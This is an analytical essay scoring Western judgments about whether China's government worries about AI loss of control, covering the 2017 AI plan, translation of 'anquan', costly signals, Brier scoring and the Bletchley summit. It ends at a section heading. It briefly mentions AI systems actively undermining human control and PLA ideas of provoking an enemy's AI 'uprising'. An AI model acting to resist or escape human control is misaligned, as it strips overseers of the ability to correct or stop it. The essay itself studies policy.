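# How judgments about Chinese attitudes to AI risk have held up since 2017

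## How can a judgment about a country's attitude to AI risk be scored?

Since 2017, when China published a national plan for artificial intelligence, Western analysts, officials and forecasters have argued about whether the Chinese government takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously. The argument affects policy. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI", according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer. Such warnings depend on beliefs about what China will do, and enough time has passed to check many of those beliefs.

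The dispute centers on loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both cases where people passively cede control and cases where AI systems actively undermine it. Experts disagree about how likely these scenarios are. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds them only weakly plausible, while the Singapore document treats highly autonomous, goal-directed systems as a possibly imminent concern. A judgment about Chinese attitudes can be scored without settling this disagreement, because a government can worry about a danger or ignore it whether or not it ever arrives.

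### The 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 20, 2017. It called for Chinese AI to be level with the most advanced countries by 2020 and for parts of it to lead the world by 2025. By 2030 China was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center", in the wording of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The word translated as "primary", *zhuyao*, can mean "major" as well as "main", and Chinese has no articles, so the goal could also be to become one major center among several. The difference matters because Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to this plan.

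The plan gives far less space to safety than to growth. In the opening part, the State Council warned of trouble for employment, law, social ethics, privacy and international relations, and called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. Its targets for 2025 included a capability for AI "security assessment and control". A passage on supervision treats employment as the near-term worry and social ethics as the long-term one. The plan comes closest to mentioning loss of control in half a sentence on international cooperation, which lists "robot alienation" (*yihua*, literally "becoming different") among the problems that countries should study together. The State Council did not explain the phrase. Elsewhere it set researchers the goal of hybrid human-machine systems whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed human levels. In 2017, "robot alienation" was the only phrase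 in the plan that could be quoted to show that Beijing had thought about runaway machines, and most of the document could be used to argue that it had not.

The State Council has since added targets for everyday use. Its 2025 opinions on "AI Plus" call for new-generation smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent penetration by 2027 (translation by CSET, 2025) and 90 percent by 2030 (Chinese text, State Council, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见*, 2025).

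### One word for safety and security

Official Chinese statements on AI risk are hard to interpret because the word *anquan* means both safety and security. The 2017 AI plan from China's State Council, *新一代人工智能发展规划*, uses the phrase *anquan jianguan* next to "robot alienation" and again in the heading of the passage on supervision. DigiChina translated it as "safety supervision" in one place and "security supervision" in the other. Both translations are defensible, but English readers can't tell from them that the Chinese phrase is the same.

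Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, explains in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that *anquan* ("safe/secure") can refer to catastrophic risks from AI, to the cybersecurity of models, or to keeping politically sensitive content out of their answers. Senior leaders had for years repeated the slogan "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan judged from the context that they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #20* reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a 2025 essay, taking its use of the slogan to suggest concern about loss of control. Official thinking may have changed in between, but the slogan can't show that because it stayed the same. A shorter version, *anquan kekong* ("safe/secure and controllable"),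 appears in the AI Plus opinions and in a city plan from July 2026, Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). The Chongqing plan uses it in a string of set phrases that also includes "innovation-driven", so its use there is almost no evidence of concern about runaway AI.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project made the sceptical case in July 2025, warning against assuming that Chinese and Western engineers who sign the same sentence about "AI safety" mean the same thing by it. Colville examined standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had released in the name of AI safety. The standards cover 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly.

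Sometimes the surrounding text narrows the meaning. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan noticed that the clause appeared close to food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, while AI-generated content was in a separate section. That placement suggests the word referred to large-scale threats to the public, though not to any particular one. An official use of *anquan* should therefore count as evidence about loss of control only where the text around it mentions that risk or rules out the other meanings.

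### Whose attitude?

It is also unclear who "China" refers to in the claim "China is worried." The 2017 plan already split the work among a leading group for reform of the science system, an office in the Ministry of Science and Technology, and an advisory committee. The Cyberspace Administration later issued the first regulations focused on AI, and by 2024 several parts of the state were competing to lead on AI governance, according to Sheehan.

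Scientists have more say in Chinese policy than their American peers do, because academics fill the government's advisory bodies, but they disagree with one another. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, Gao Wen, who runs a major AI laboratory and has lectured the Politburo on AI, said human-level general AI was a distant prospect. At the same event, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab, argued that research urgently needed to shift toward safety. Yet Gao had co-written a 2021 paper that described catastrophe as the default outcome of AI improving itself until it far surpasses people. Someone can think a danger is grave without thinking it is near, and a careless judge will confuse the two opinions.

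Public statements by Chinese experts also may not reflect what the speakers believe. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* considers whether a prominent scientist might be delivering an official message, posing as a member of a farsighted global elite, or saying what he believes. It argues that a show for foreigners is unlikely, since most of the statements come from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences. That is a good argument against deception aimed abroad, but it doesn't rule out other motives. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, for example, spoke early about the unreliability of AI and is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security.

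Chinese companies also have room to act on their own, and their actions can differ from the commitments they sign. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. We can therefore infer little about the Politburo's attitude from a professor's alarm, or about the regulator's from a company's silence. A judgment has to specify which of these groups it describes before anyone can check it.

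### Turning a judgment into something that can fail

A judgment can be scored if it has an author, a date and an observable consequence.

A judgment must be in its author's own words to be scored, because opponents paraphrase each other badly. A remark reported only at second hand doesn't qualify. For example, according to Transformer, which cites the *New Yorker*, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash program to build general AI. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The claim would be a good one to score, but it comes from other people's memory of a conversation, which isn't a fair basis for judging him.

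The date fixes what the author could have known and the deadline for the judgment. The observable consequence is harder to establish because attitudes can't be seen directly. To test a claim like "Beijing doesn't care about loss of control", a scorer has to know what the author expected to see, or not to see, if it were true, and this is often unclear from the text. Sheehan handled this well in 2024 by naming an indicator in advance, namely whether China creates or empowers institutions that work on the safety of the most advanced AI.

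An invented example shows how the verdicts work. In March 2020, an analyst writes: "By the end of 2023 the government of Ruritania will open an institute that tests AI systems for loss of control, and will give it the power to block their release."

| Verdict | When it applies | In the Ruritanian case |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Events matched the judgment | The institute opens in 2022 with the power to block releases |
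| Failed | Events contradicted it, or the deadline passed without them | No institute exists at the end of 2023 |
| Mixed | One part came true and another did not | The institute opens but can only give advice |
| Still open | Time has not run out | The analyst had written "by the end of 2030", and there is no institute yet |
| Too vague to score | No event could contradict it | The analyst had written "Ruritania will wake up to AI risk" |

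If the institute opens in February 2024, after the deadline, the verdict is "failed". A fair scorer will mention the near miss but won't move the deadline, because that would make every verdict negotiable. "Too vague" also has to remain a separate verdict, because dropping vague judgments makes the judges look more precise than they were, and counting those judgments as failures penalizes people for claims they never made.

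### What different acts reveal

Signals are much better evidence of attitudes when they are costly to the sender. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, an international relations paper, explains that a signal distinguishes resolved senders from unresolved ones when the unresolved would be unlikely to accept its cost. The sender may incur that cost at the start, for example by spending money on a laboratory (sunk costs), or may make a commitment that would harm it later if broken (tying hands). In a 2023 brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the idea to AI. They gave public commitments to test models as an example of tying hands, and licensing requirements for algorithms as an example of sunk costs.

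By that standard, speeches rank last, because they take little effort and officials reuse the phrases. Signatures rank a little higher, because a government or company that breaks a public promise may damage its reputation, though only slightly if the promise requires nothing specific. Creating an institution is stronger evidence, because it takes money, staff and a fight between ministries over who will run it. This holds only if the institution works on the risk in question and exists in more than name.

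Binding rules are stronger evidence still, because companies must pay to comply and officials must enforce them, but they are evidence only about the subject they cover. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that control of politically sensitive content was the main driver of China's binding AI rules. The standards that Colville described are strong evidence of concern about such content, but almost no evidence of concern about loss of control. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration released in September 2025, names loss of control and proposes "circuit breakers" for extreme situations, but it is guidance without legal force.

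For documents like the framework, the intended audience is a second clue. Sheehan and Singer reasoned that a text written for Chinese ministries and developers is more likely to reflect real thinking than one written for foreigners, which would be mainly diplomacy. They leaned toward thinking the framework was meant for a domestic audience, partly because it was released during China's own Cybersecurity Week and not at the United Nations General Assembly a week later. The official English translation suggests a foreign audience, so this is a moderate inference.

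The highest level is restraint, when a government or company gives up something valuable because of the risk, for example by delaying a powerful system. The stated reason also matters here. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* records that Chinese regulators moved fast to restrict the AI agent OpenClaw at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. They gave up a popular tool, but the reason they cited was data security.

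Attendance at a meeting can therefore settle one judgment but provide little evidence for another. If China sends a delegation, the prediction that it will not come is wrong. But its attendance doesn't establish that it is worried about AI risk, because governments go to meetings for many reasons. China attended Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and signed its declaration. Sheehan observed that the declaration placed no new requirements on anyone and that Chinese officials had long feared exclusion from international rule-making. That fear would have been reason enough to attend, whether or not they were worried about AI risk.

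As an example with invented numbers, suppose an observer gives even odds that Ruritania's leaders worry about losing control of AI. Worried leaders would send a delegation to a safety summit 90 percent of the time, and unworried leaders who want influence over the talks would send one 80 percent of the time. If a delegation arrives, the chance that the leaders are worried rises only from 50 percent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53 percent. Suppose instead that the leaders delay a valuable AI system, citing fears of losing control, which worried leaders would do 30 percent of the time and unworried leaders 3 percent of the time. The chance then rises from 50 percent to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.03), or 91 percent.

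If they don't delay it, the chance falls only to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.97), or 42 percent. Restraint is difficult even for people who sincerely want it, especially in a country whose leaders fear falling behind. A lack of restraint is therefore only weak evidence of indifference, whereas restraint would be much stronger evidence of concern.

### Judgments with numbers attached

A verdict doesn't reflect how confident a forecast was. If a forecaster gave probabilities, we can also test their calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent chance should happen. A single forecast isn't enough to judge calibration, because an event with a 70 percent chance fails to happen three times in ten.

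The Brier score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average, and lower is better. If a forecaster gave an 80 percent chance that a Chinese delegation would attend a summit and it did, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the delegation had stayed away, the score would have been (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question always gets 0.25, which is a useful benchmark for whether a forecaster knew anything.

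Squaring the error also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but announces *q*, their expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who exaggerates or hedges should therefore expect a worse score.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without earning a good Brier score. If governments accept 70 percent of such invitations, someone who says "70 percent" every time will be well calibrated but will have no idea which invitations Beijing will turn down. Most judgments about China don't include a probability. They can receive verdicts but not Brier scores, because a scorer who later turned "probably" into 65 percent would be scoring their own forecast rather than the author's.

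### Where the method can mislead

Hindsight is the most obvious hazard. In 2017, "robot alienation" was one unexplained phrase in a long plan for industrial growth. A reader who knows that the 2025 framework names loss of control can go back to that plan, find the phrase, and decide that the concern was there all along and that anyone who missed it was careless. The best protection is to use the judgment's own wording to decide what we should observe if it is right, before looking at what happened, and to ask what evidence existed when it was published. This protection is imperfect because nobody can fully forget how things turned out.

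Selective quotation is harder to correct. Critics are more likely to quote a bold forecast that failed than a cautious one that came true, so a sample of judgments gathered from later criticism will contain too many failures. Transformer's article has this bias because its author chose quotations to show that the tech industry had overstated the race with China. That doesn't make the quotations false, but the share of failures among them can't be used to estimate how often analysts are wrong. Searching the original publications just as hard for judgments that held up reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because forgotten successes are difficult to find.

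Some judgments change what they describe. An analyst who predicts that Beijing will boycott a summit may prompt the hosts to try harder with the invitation, and the prediction may then be scored as wrong even though it was useful. A prediction can also help make itself true. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Transformer quotes, fears that the story of a race for decisive advantage could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. One anecdote lends this some support. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If those people lose the argument, the forecast that China would not build guardrails will have come true partly because of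 the forecasters.

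## What did analysts conclude between 2017 and 2022, and how has it aged?

The main Western assessments from these years were mostly about weapons. Their readers in Washington wanted to know what AI would do for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, and the assessments covered Chinese attitudes to danger only incidentally. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) limited her subject in a footnote to narrow AI, such as computer vision and robotic swarms. This excluded the general systems that people most fear losing control of. Most of the judgments that can be scored are therefore about related questions, and the verdicts apply only partly to loss of control.

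### Would Chinese commanders keep people in charge?

Elsa Kania wrote her study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, using Chinese military journals, official plans, patents and press reports. She found that AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had deeply impressed PLA officers. Some PLA theorists expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human thought. Commanders would then have to move from being "in the loop", taking part in each decision, to being "on the loop", supervising and keeping the final say.

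Kania concluded that the PLA might be less reluctant than the US military to take people out of the loop entirely. But she thought it was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon, partly because senior Chinese officers like to keep decisions to themselves. Some of them practice "skip-echelon command", bypassing intermediate ranks to direct small units. An army that distrusts its subordinates may find machines attractive, but it may also refuse to give them any authority. The Communist Party had a recent reason for caution, because Tencent had just shut down two chatbots that had called the Party "corrupt and incompetent".

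According to the study, PLA strategists had discussed ways to make an enemy lose control of its own AI, so that the machines staged an "uprising". At least some Chinese military writers had therefore thought about loss of control by 2017, though as something to inflict on an opponent.

The claim that the PLA might be less reluctant is too vague to score, because "might" allows for any outcome, from keeping a person in every loop to removing them all. The claim that full autonomy was not imminent held up, as far as public evidence shows. In a follow-up, *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) found that weapons described or advertised as autonomous had so far built on older Chinese strengths in unmanned vehicles and missiles. She also found their sophistication hard to evaluate, which makes the verdict on autonomy less certain, since armies hide their best systems. Her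 point about centralized command fits the November 2024 agreement between Xi Jinping and President Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense whom Kania quotes, predicted much more confidently that authoritarian regimes "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" because they see people as the weakness in the machine. Work gave no deadline, and such a shift could take decades, so his prediction is also too vague to score. His reasoning was weaker than Kania's because he assumed that distrust of people pushes regimes only toward automation.

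The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created, published its final report in March 2021. Its chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* found little evidence that China or Russia had procedures as rigorous as the Pentagon's for testing autonomous weapons and using them lawfully. Neither country had published an equivalent of the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, and the Chinese manufacturer Ziyan was advertising a drone, the Blowfish A3, as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. The finding was accurate as a description of the public record in 2021, but it is weaker evidence of what the PLA did in private. The commissioners acknowledged this limit when they called the Chinese and Russian processes "secret, if they exist at all".

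They went further when they explained why the United States should not join a ban on autonomous weapons, writing that "commitments from states such as Russia or China likely would be empty ones." No such ban exists, so this prediction has not been tested. The commissioners also argued that compliance could not be verified. If they were right, the prediction may remain untested even under a ban, because inspectors could not tell whether a weapon was autonomous.

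The commissioners' evidence about China was also thin. It consisted of the manufacturer's advertising and the export of armed drones, which no treaty forbade. Their example of a country fielding risky and poorly tested weapons was Russia, which had used unreliable ground robots in Syria.

The same chapter recommends asking Beijing to pledge that only humans will authorize nuclear weapons use. NSCAI conceded that nobody could verify this pledge either, but thought it could still be stabilizing. The two positions are compatible if China has its own reasons to keep a nuclear pledge and none to keep a ban on autonomous weapons. In that case, the value of a Chinese commitment depends on what China is promising, and a general remark about empty commitments is not much help.

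The chapter's more modest observations have aged better. The commissioners noted that Chinese participants in unofficial talks had been hesitant about a nuclear pledge, but did not predict that Beijing would refuse one. They also saw growing Chinese interest in formal talks about military AI. That observation has held up reasonably well, since the two governments later held official talks about AI.

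These distinctions soon disappeared in retelling. The commissioners wrote that competitors were "unlikely to adhere" to the same ethical and legal standards, but Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* summarized them as claiming that Russia and China could not be relied on to follow ethical standards. Anyone scoring the prediction from the summary would be judging a firmer claim than the commission made.

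### Did officials mean what they said about an arms race?

Gregory Allen, an American analyst of military AI, made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 for diplomatic, military and business conferences. He reported in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) that Chinese officials had begun to express concern about an AI arms race. He also judged that most of the leadership saw greater military use of AI as inevitable and was pursuing it aggressively.

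Allen's evidence for the concern came mainly from speeches and private conversations. Fu Ying, a senior legislator and former diplomat, told a Beijing conference in July 2018 that China wanted countries to cooperate to prevent the threat of AI. A scholar at a PLA think tank privately supported something like arms control for AI in cybersecurity and military robots, but doubted that anyone could monitor it. One official worried that governments would attack more readily if they had no soldiers to lose. Allen told Vincent (2019), a reporter for The Verge, that an official had described a scenario in which the use of a drone led to unintended escalation.

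An executive of the Chinese arms company Norinco told a defense forum in October 2018 that "there will be no people fighting" on future battlefields. The Chinese drone maker Ziyan had already sold an earlier Blowfish model to the United Arab Emirates.

Both of Allen's judgments held. Later work by CSET found that many Chinese experts remained concerned that AI developments in either country could undermine strategic stability or cause unintended escalation. This supports Allen's judgment about concern, though he had written about officials, not experts. The NSCAI chapter published two years later described China as still pursuing greater autonomy across a range of military systems.

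It is less clear how much weight the expressions of concern deserve. An official risks little by voicing concern to a visiting American, and CNAS notes that Fu plays an important role in advancing Chinese interests before American think tank audiences. A September 2018 white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, urged Beijing to avoid an AI arms race, and Allen cited it as evidence of Chinese concern. But one section of the white paper summarized Allen's own earlier report on AI and national security. Some of the worry that American visitors heard may have come from American publications, which Chinese institutions routinely translated. Such worry could still be sincere, but it would be weaker evidence of an independent Chinese view.

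Allen considered whether the officials were insincere. He didn't think the weapons programs proved it, because governments have often lamented arms races while taking part in them. Allen thought the strongest sign of insincerity was a paper that China submitted to the United Nations in April 2018. It supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have been useless. The ban would have covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started. No general would want such a weapon, so China's offer to give it up was very weak evidence of sincerity.

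The worry Allen recorded was that states would misjudge each other and slide into war. An army can fear that without having any opinion about AI systems that resist correction. CAICT's white paper covered a very different subject. In the excerpts translated in DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)*, it sorted the risks of AI to cyberspace into cybersecurity, data security, algorithmic security and information security.

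### Was anyone in China discussing safety?

The closest thing to a direct assessment of Chinese thinking about AI safety came from the AI safety community. Jeffrey Ding wrote *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group known for its work on catastrophic risk. One of the four "myths" he set out to correct was that there was "little to no discussion" of AI ethics and safety in China. He wrote that substantive discussions were emerging, though without a consensus on where AI development should lead. The myth was familiar enough that 80,000 Hours, whose podcast is for people choosing careers on problems such as AI risk, opened the episode *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* by asking listeners whether they had heard it.

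Ding had found a November 2017 book by Tencent's research institute and CAICT with a chapter on the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines that Western researchers had drawn up that year. The chapter called for strong regulations and "controlling spells" for AI. At the book's launch seminar, the dean of Tsinghua University's law school said that people should embrace AI and not worry too much about it, while another legal scholar argued for dealing with the problems before they arose. Two computer scientists, Zhou Zhihua and Huang Tiejun, published differing views on general AI in the bulletin of the China Computer Federation in January and February 2018, just before Ding's report appeared.

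Ding's judgment fairly clearly held up. Within a little over three years, Chinese institutions had published principles, a technical paper and official norms that all dealt with keeping AI under control. His claim was also modest, because "emerging" discussion requires only that some people are talking, and he noted that other Chinese AI leaders dismissed calls for regulation.

He made a second judgment that was less flattering to China, that its engagement with Western institutions on AI safety was low. Here he had numbers, for which he thanked the researcher Brian Tse:

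- Of more than 150 people at the 2017 Asilomar conference, one worked at a Chinese institution.
- The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, had funded 37 researchers through its AI safety program, none of them at a Chinese institution.
- Of 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed the institute's open letter against autonomous weapons, three were based at Chinese institutions, all of them at the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

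Ding estimated elsewhere in the report that China had 13.1 percent of the world's AI experts. If Chinese researchers had made up the same share of the letter's signatories, about 450 would have signed. The gap is too large to be chance, but it measures contact with one American organization and willingness to sign its letter, and a Chinese researcher could have had political reasons to avoid a public campaign about weapons. In 2019, CNAS used the same count to suggest that Chinese researchers were less concerned than Western ones. It rightly warned that the evidence was limited, since the count is much better evidence of low engagement than of low concern.

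The judgment that Chinese engagement was low was accurate for 2018 but would have been wrong by late 2023. Sheehan records that Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in an October 2023 paper warning of human extinction. Yao and three other prominent Chinese computer scientists then signed a joint statement with foreign colleagues at the first International Dialogues on AI Safety, he writes. By that point, the Asilomar attendance list was outdated as evidence of Chinese engagement.

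These assessments agree, but they shouldn't count as independent. Ding thanked Kania for comments, and Allen thanked both of them. Paul Scharre of CNAS wrote the preface to Kania's study. Allen thanked him too, and NSCAI's chapter cites his book on autonomous weapons several times. A small group was reading the Chinese sources, and a mistake by one of them could easily have spread to the rest.

### The signals, and when they appeared

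Three documents from 2019 to 2021 now look like early signs of Chinese concern about losing control of AI. Most of the analysts' assessments were written before these documents appeared.

| Date | Western assessment | Chinese document |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Kania | |
| March 2018 | Ding | |
| February 2019 | CNAS | |
| May 2019 | | Beijing AI Principles |
| March 2021 | NSCAI | |
| June 2021 | | Gao Wen's co-authored paper |
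| September 2021 | | Science ministry committee's ethical norms |
| March 2022 | | Rules on recommendation algorithms take effect |
| January 2023 | | Rules on deepfakes take effect |

In 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, published the Beijing AI Principles together with leading universities, institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance. The principles call for continuing research into the potential risks of general AI and superintelligence, and for cooperation to avoid a malicious AI race. This language is much closer to that of Western safety researchers than to the "robot alienation" of the 2017 plan. But the principles are voluntary, and organizations all over the world were publishing similar lists that year. Ding had also found a motive for such texts that was unrelated to fear. The Tencent book called for China to take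 the lead in AI ethics so that it could go from being a follower to a leader.

Gao Wen's paper is a stronger signal because it is plainly about loss of control. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists Gao as the last of seven authors. It appeared in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government. The paper traces the danger to three sources: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that people cannot control. It proposes judging a general AI system by its capabilities, motivation and behavior. It recommends making models interpretable, strictly limiting the values at a system's foundation, and choosing its motivations before it is used, and it calls for more international cooperation.

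The journal's English title for the paper translates *anquan* as "security", although most of the paper is about what English speakers call safety. An analyst scanning English titles in 2021 could have mistaken it for a paper on cybersecurity. The Chinese name of the series it appeared in adds to the confusion by combining *anquan* with *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable", a phrase Chinese officials use for freedom from foreign technology.

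The norms of September 2021 came from an expert committee on AI governance under the Ministry of Science and Technology. One of the six norms calls on developers and users to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan calls this the first hint that concern about the most advanced AI was entering policy discussion, but he also points out that the norms were soft law from a single ministry. The phrase is also ambiguous, because the same norm lists people's rights to refuse an AI service, to leave an interaction with an AI system and to stop the system's operation at any time. "Human control" could refer to a customer's ability to switch off a chatbot as easily as to society's ability to remain in charge of AI. The sentence looked more important after October 2023, when Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used nearly the same words, which nobody could have foreseen in 2021.

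Over the following year the Cyberspace Administration issued China's first binding rules aimed at AI. One set covers recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose what appears in a news feed, and the other covers deepfakes. They require some providers to carry out *anquan* evaluations of their algorithms. Sheehan found that these evaluations, though they sound like safety tests, were meant to prevent content that was politically sensitive or that infringed on citizens' economic and social rights. In 2022 the rules were evidence only of concern about online content, but they created tools, including these evaluations, that regulators could later apply to other dangers.

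### Did the analysts miss them?

It would be hindsight to blame these analysts for overlooking the three documents, which were mostly unavailable when they wrote. Kania, Ding and Allen published before any of the three existed. NSCAI could have used the Beijing AI Principles, but its chapter dealt with weapons, and a voluntary text from research institutes has little bearing on those. Gao's paper went online three months after NSCAI reported.

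Analysts did have weaker signals, but they could reasonably discount them. In October 2018 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI, at which he told officials to study and guard against its potential risks and to keep it "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". When Allen described the session, he quoted Xi on reaching the front rank and on keeping core technologies in Chinese hands, but left out the sentence about risk. Including it would have served readers better, but if the slogan was about national control of the technology, as Sheehan judged, it would not have changed a careful reader's conclusion. Many documents also opened with the same sentiment, so its presence did not show whether an institution was worried about risk or was following the leadership. For example, the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from CAICT and a research arm of JD.com, opens by observing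 that AI contains risks as well as opportunities and then turns to Xi's remarks at the 2018 session.

Analysts writing from mid-2021 onward had evidence that earlier ones lacked. By then, one of the few scientists with access to the Politburo had put his name to an argument that general AI would by default end in catastrophe. A claim in 2022 that no leading Chinese scientist worried about this would have been false, and the paper that disproved it was freely available in Chinese, with an English abstract. Allen had warned about this kind of gap in 2019. He noticed that Chinese officials knew American reports on AI well, and he urged Washington to become equally good at translating and circulating Chinese ones.

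### Was it really unclear?

In August 2024 Sheehan wrote that for most of the previous five years it had been unclear whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared concerns about extreme risks. That period began around August 2019, so his claim is correct only if the uncertainty lasted until at least early 2022.

For policymakers it did. For about 50 of the 60 months, until October 2023, the clearest official statement was a line in a nonbinding document from one ministry, and the binding rules dealt with other issues. Even after that, Sheehan didn't consider the matter settled.

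His reading holds for Chinese scientists in general, but not if it means that none of them were concerned. The Beijing AI Principles came before the period began, and Gao's paper appeared less than two years into it. Sheehan himself dates the first public concern among elite scientists to around 2020. From June 2021 it was clear that some very prominent Chinese scientists took extreme risks seriously, but nothing published in these years measured how many of their colleagues agreed.

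If the evidence was this thin, confident claims in either direction went beyond it. On the American side, Work's prediction went too far, and so did NSCAI's remark about empty commitments, even with the word "likely". The common belief that there was little or no discussion of safety in China was wrong by early 2018. Fu Ying overreached in the opposite direction in July 2018, when she told her audience that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed about the threat of AI to mankind. Eight months earlier, speakers at the Tencent book launch had disagreed about whether AI was much to worry about, and six years later Gao and Yao still disagreed in public about how near the danger was.

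The more careful authors were harder to prove wrong, partly because they claimed less. Kania wrote that it was too early for a clear conclusion about how much the PLA would automate command. That was an accurate account of the evidence in 2017, but it earns no credit under the scoring method because no later event could have contradicted it. Ding did best on attitudes. He made a limited claim about something he could observe, supported it with Chinese texts that few of his readers could have found, and took contrary evidence into account.

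## Did China stay away from AI safety summits?

Britain invited the Chinese government to the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Analysts that autumn had to judge whether China would attend, a prediction that was unusually easy to check. China did attend, and it has attended all three summits since, though it has been more selective about what it signs.

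### What did people expect?

People in Britain made three easily confused claims: that the government should not invite China, that China might not come, and that China would never agree to anything. The first was advice, so the arrival of a Chinese delegation could not prove it wrong.

Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw China's invitation in a letter in the last week of October. She wrote that Beijing had "a fundamentally different attitude to the West about AI" and saw it as a means of state control and a tool for national security, according to *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*. HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* also quotes her as saying that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at the summit. Truss was not forecasting a boycott, since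 she would have had little reason to make the request if she had expected China to stay away.

Some researchers worried instead that Britain would leave China out. Garfinkel and Heim, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, summarized a workshop that the research group GovAI held before the summit. Several participants thought Bletchley might be the only chance to bring China into productive talks on governing AI, because the G7 and the OECD, both dominated by rich democracies, would exclude it by default and the United Nations might struggle to make progress. They also thought China would more readily accept rules it had helped to write. One participant opposed inviting China because its presence could make the summit less productive.

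Doubts about whether China would come grew in the final week. On October 26, Sunak told reporters that he could not say "with 100% certainty" that China would attend. His deputy, Oliver Dowden, said Beijing had accepted and added, "We do expect them to come", according to The Independent's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023). On October 30, the London foreign policy institute Chatham House wrote in *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) that China seemed to be leaving room for a last-minute withdrawal, particularly because the United States had just tightened its controls on AI technology. By October 31, The National (2023) was reporting that China would probably send Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, along with people from the foreign ministry, Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

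None of these people firmly predicted that China would stay away. The public record from that October contains more doubt and opposition than forecasts, so it would be unfair to score the skeptics as if they had predicted a boycott. Dowden's expectation and The National's report both proved correct. Sunak's refusal to promise that China would attend and Chatham House's uncertainty were compatible with either outcome, so they are too vague to score. Both were reasonable at the time, because the new American chip controls were less than two weeks old and Sunak would have taken a needless risk by guaranteeing China's attendance.

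The claim that China would never sign anything is harder to trace. It is best known from Sunak, who said after the summit that some people had opposed inviting China and others had said Britain "would never get an agreement with them". "Both were wrong," he told reporters, according to Reuters. Sunak was paraphrasing opponents he didn't name, so the claim can't be held against anyone in particular. Truss had predicted something different, that China would not keep its word.

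### What happened at Bletchley

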